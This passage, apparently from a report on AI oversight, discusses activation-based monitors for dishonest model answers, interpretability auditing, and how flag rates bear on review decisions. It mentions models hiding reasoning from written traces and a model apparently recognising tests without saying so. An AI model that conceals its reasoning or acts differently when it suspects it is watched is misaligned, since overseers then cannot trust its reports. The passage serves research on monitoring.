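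For a decision about one monitor in familiar conditions, measured error rates seem to matter more than whether the monitor's direction represents dishonesty. But the rates apply only to answers like those in the test, and new topics or further training could change them. Knowing what the monitor responds to helps predict when they will change. A developer who plans to remove dishonesty by editing the model also needs evidence from interventions.

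### Monitoring and auditing at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

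*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers then checked the audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques.

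A developer can use a monitor without relying on it alone, because reviewing a flagged answer and trusting an unflagged one are separate decisions with separate thresholds. Suppose 1% of answers are dishonest, and a monitor flags 20% of the dishonest answers and 1% of the honest ones. A flag then raises the probability of dishonesty from 1% to 17%, which is enough to justify a review, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.8%.

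Suppose that missing a dishonest answer is 200 times as bad as running another check on an honest one. The check is then worthwhile when the probability that an answer is dishonest is above 0.5%. For an unflagged answer, the probability is still above that threshold, so the developer should keep the check. With the earlier monitor, which caught 70% of dishonest answers, the probability would be 0.3%, and the developer could drop the check. But that depends on the monitor catching real dishonest answers at the same rate, and detection rates measured on deliberately trained behaviours can be several times too high.
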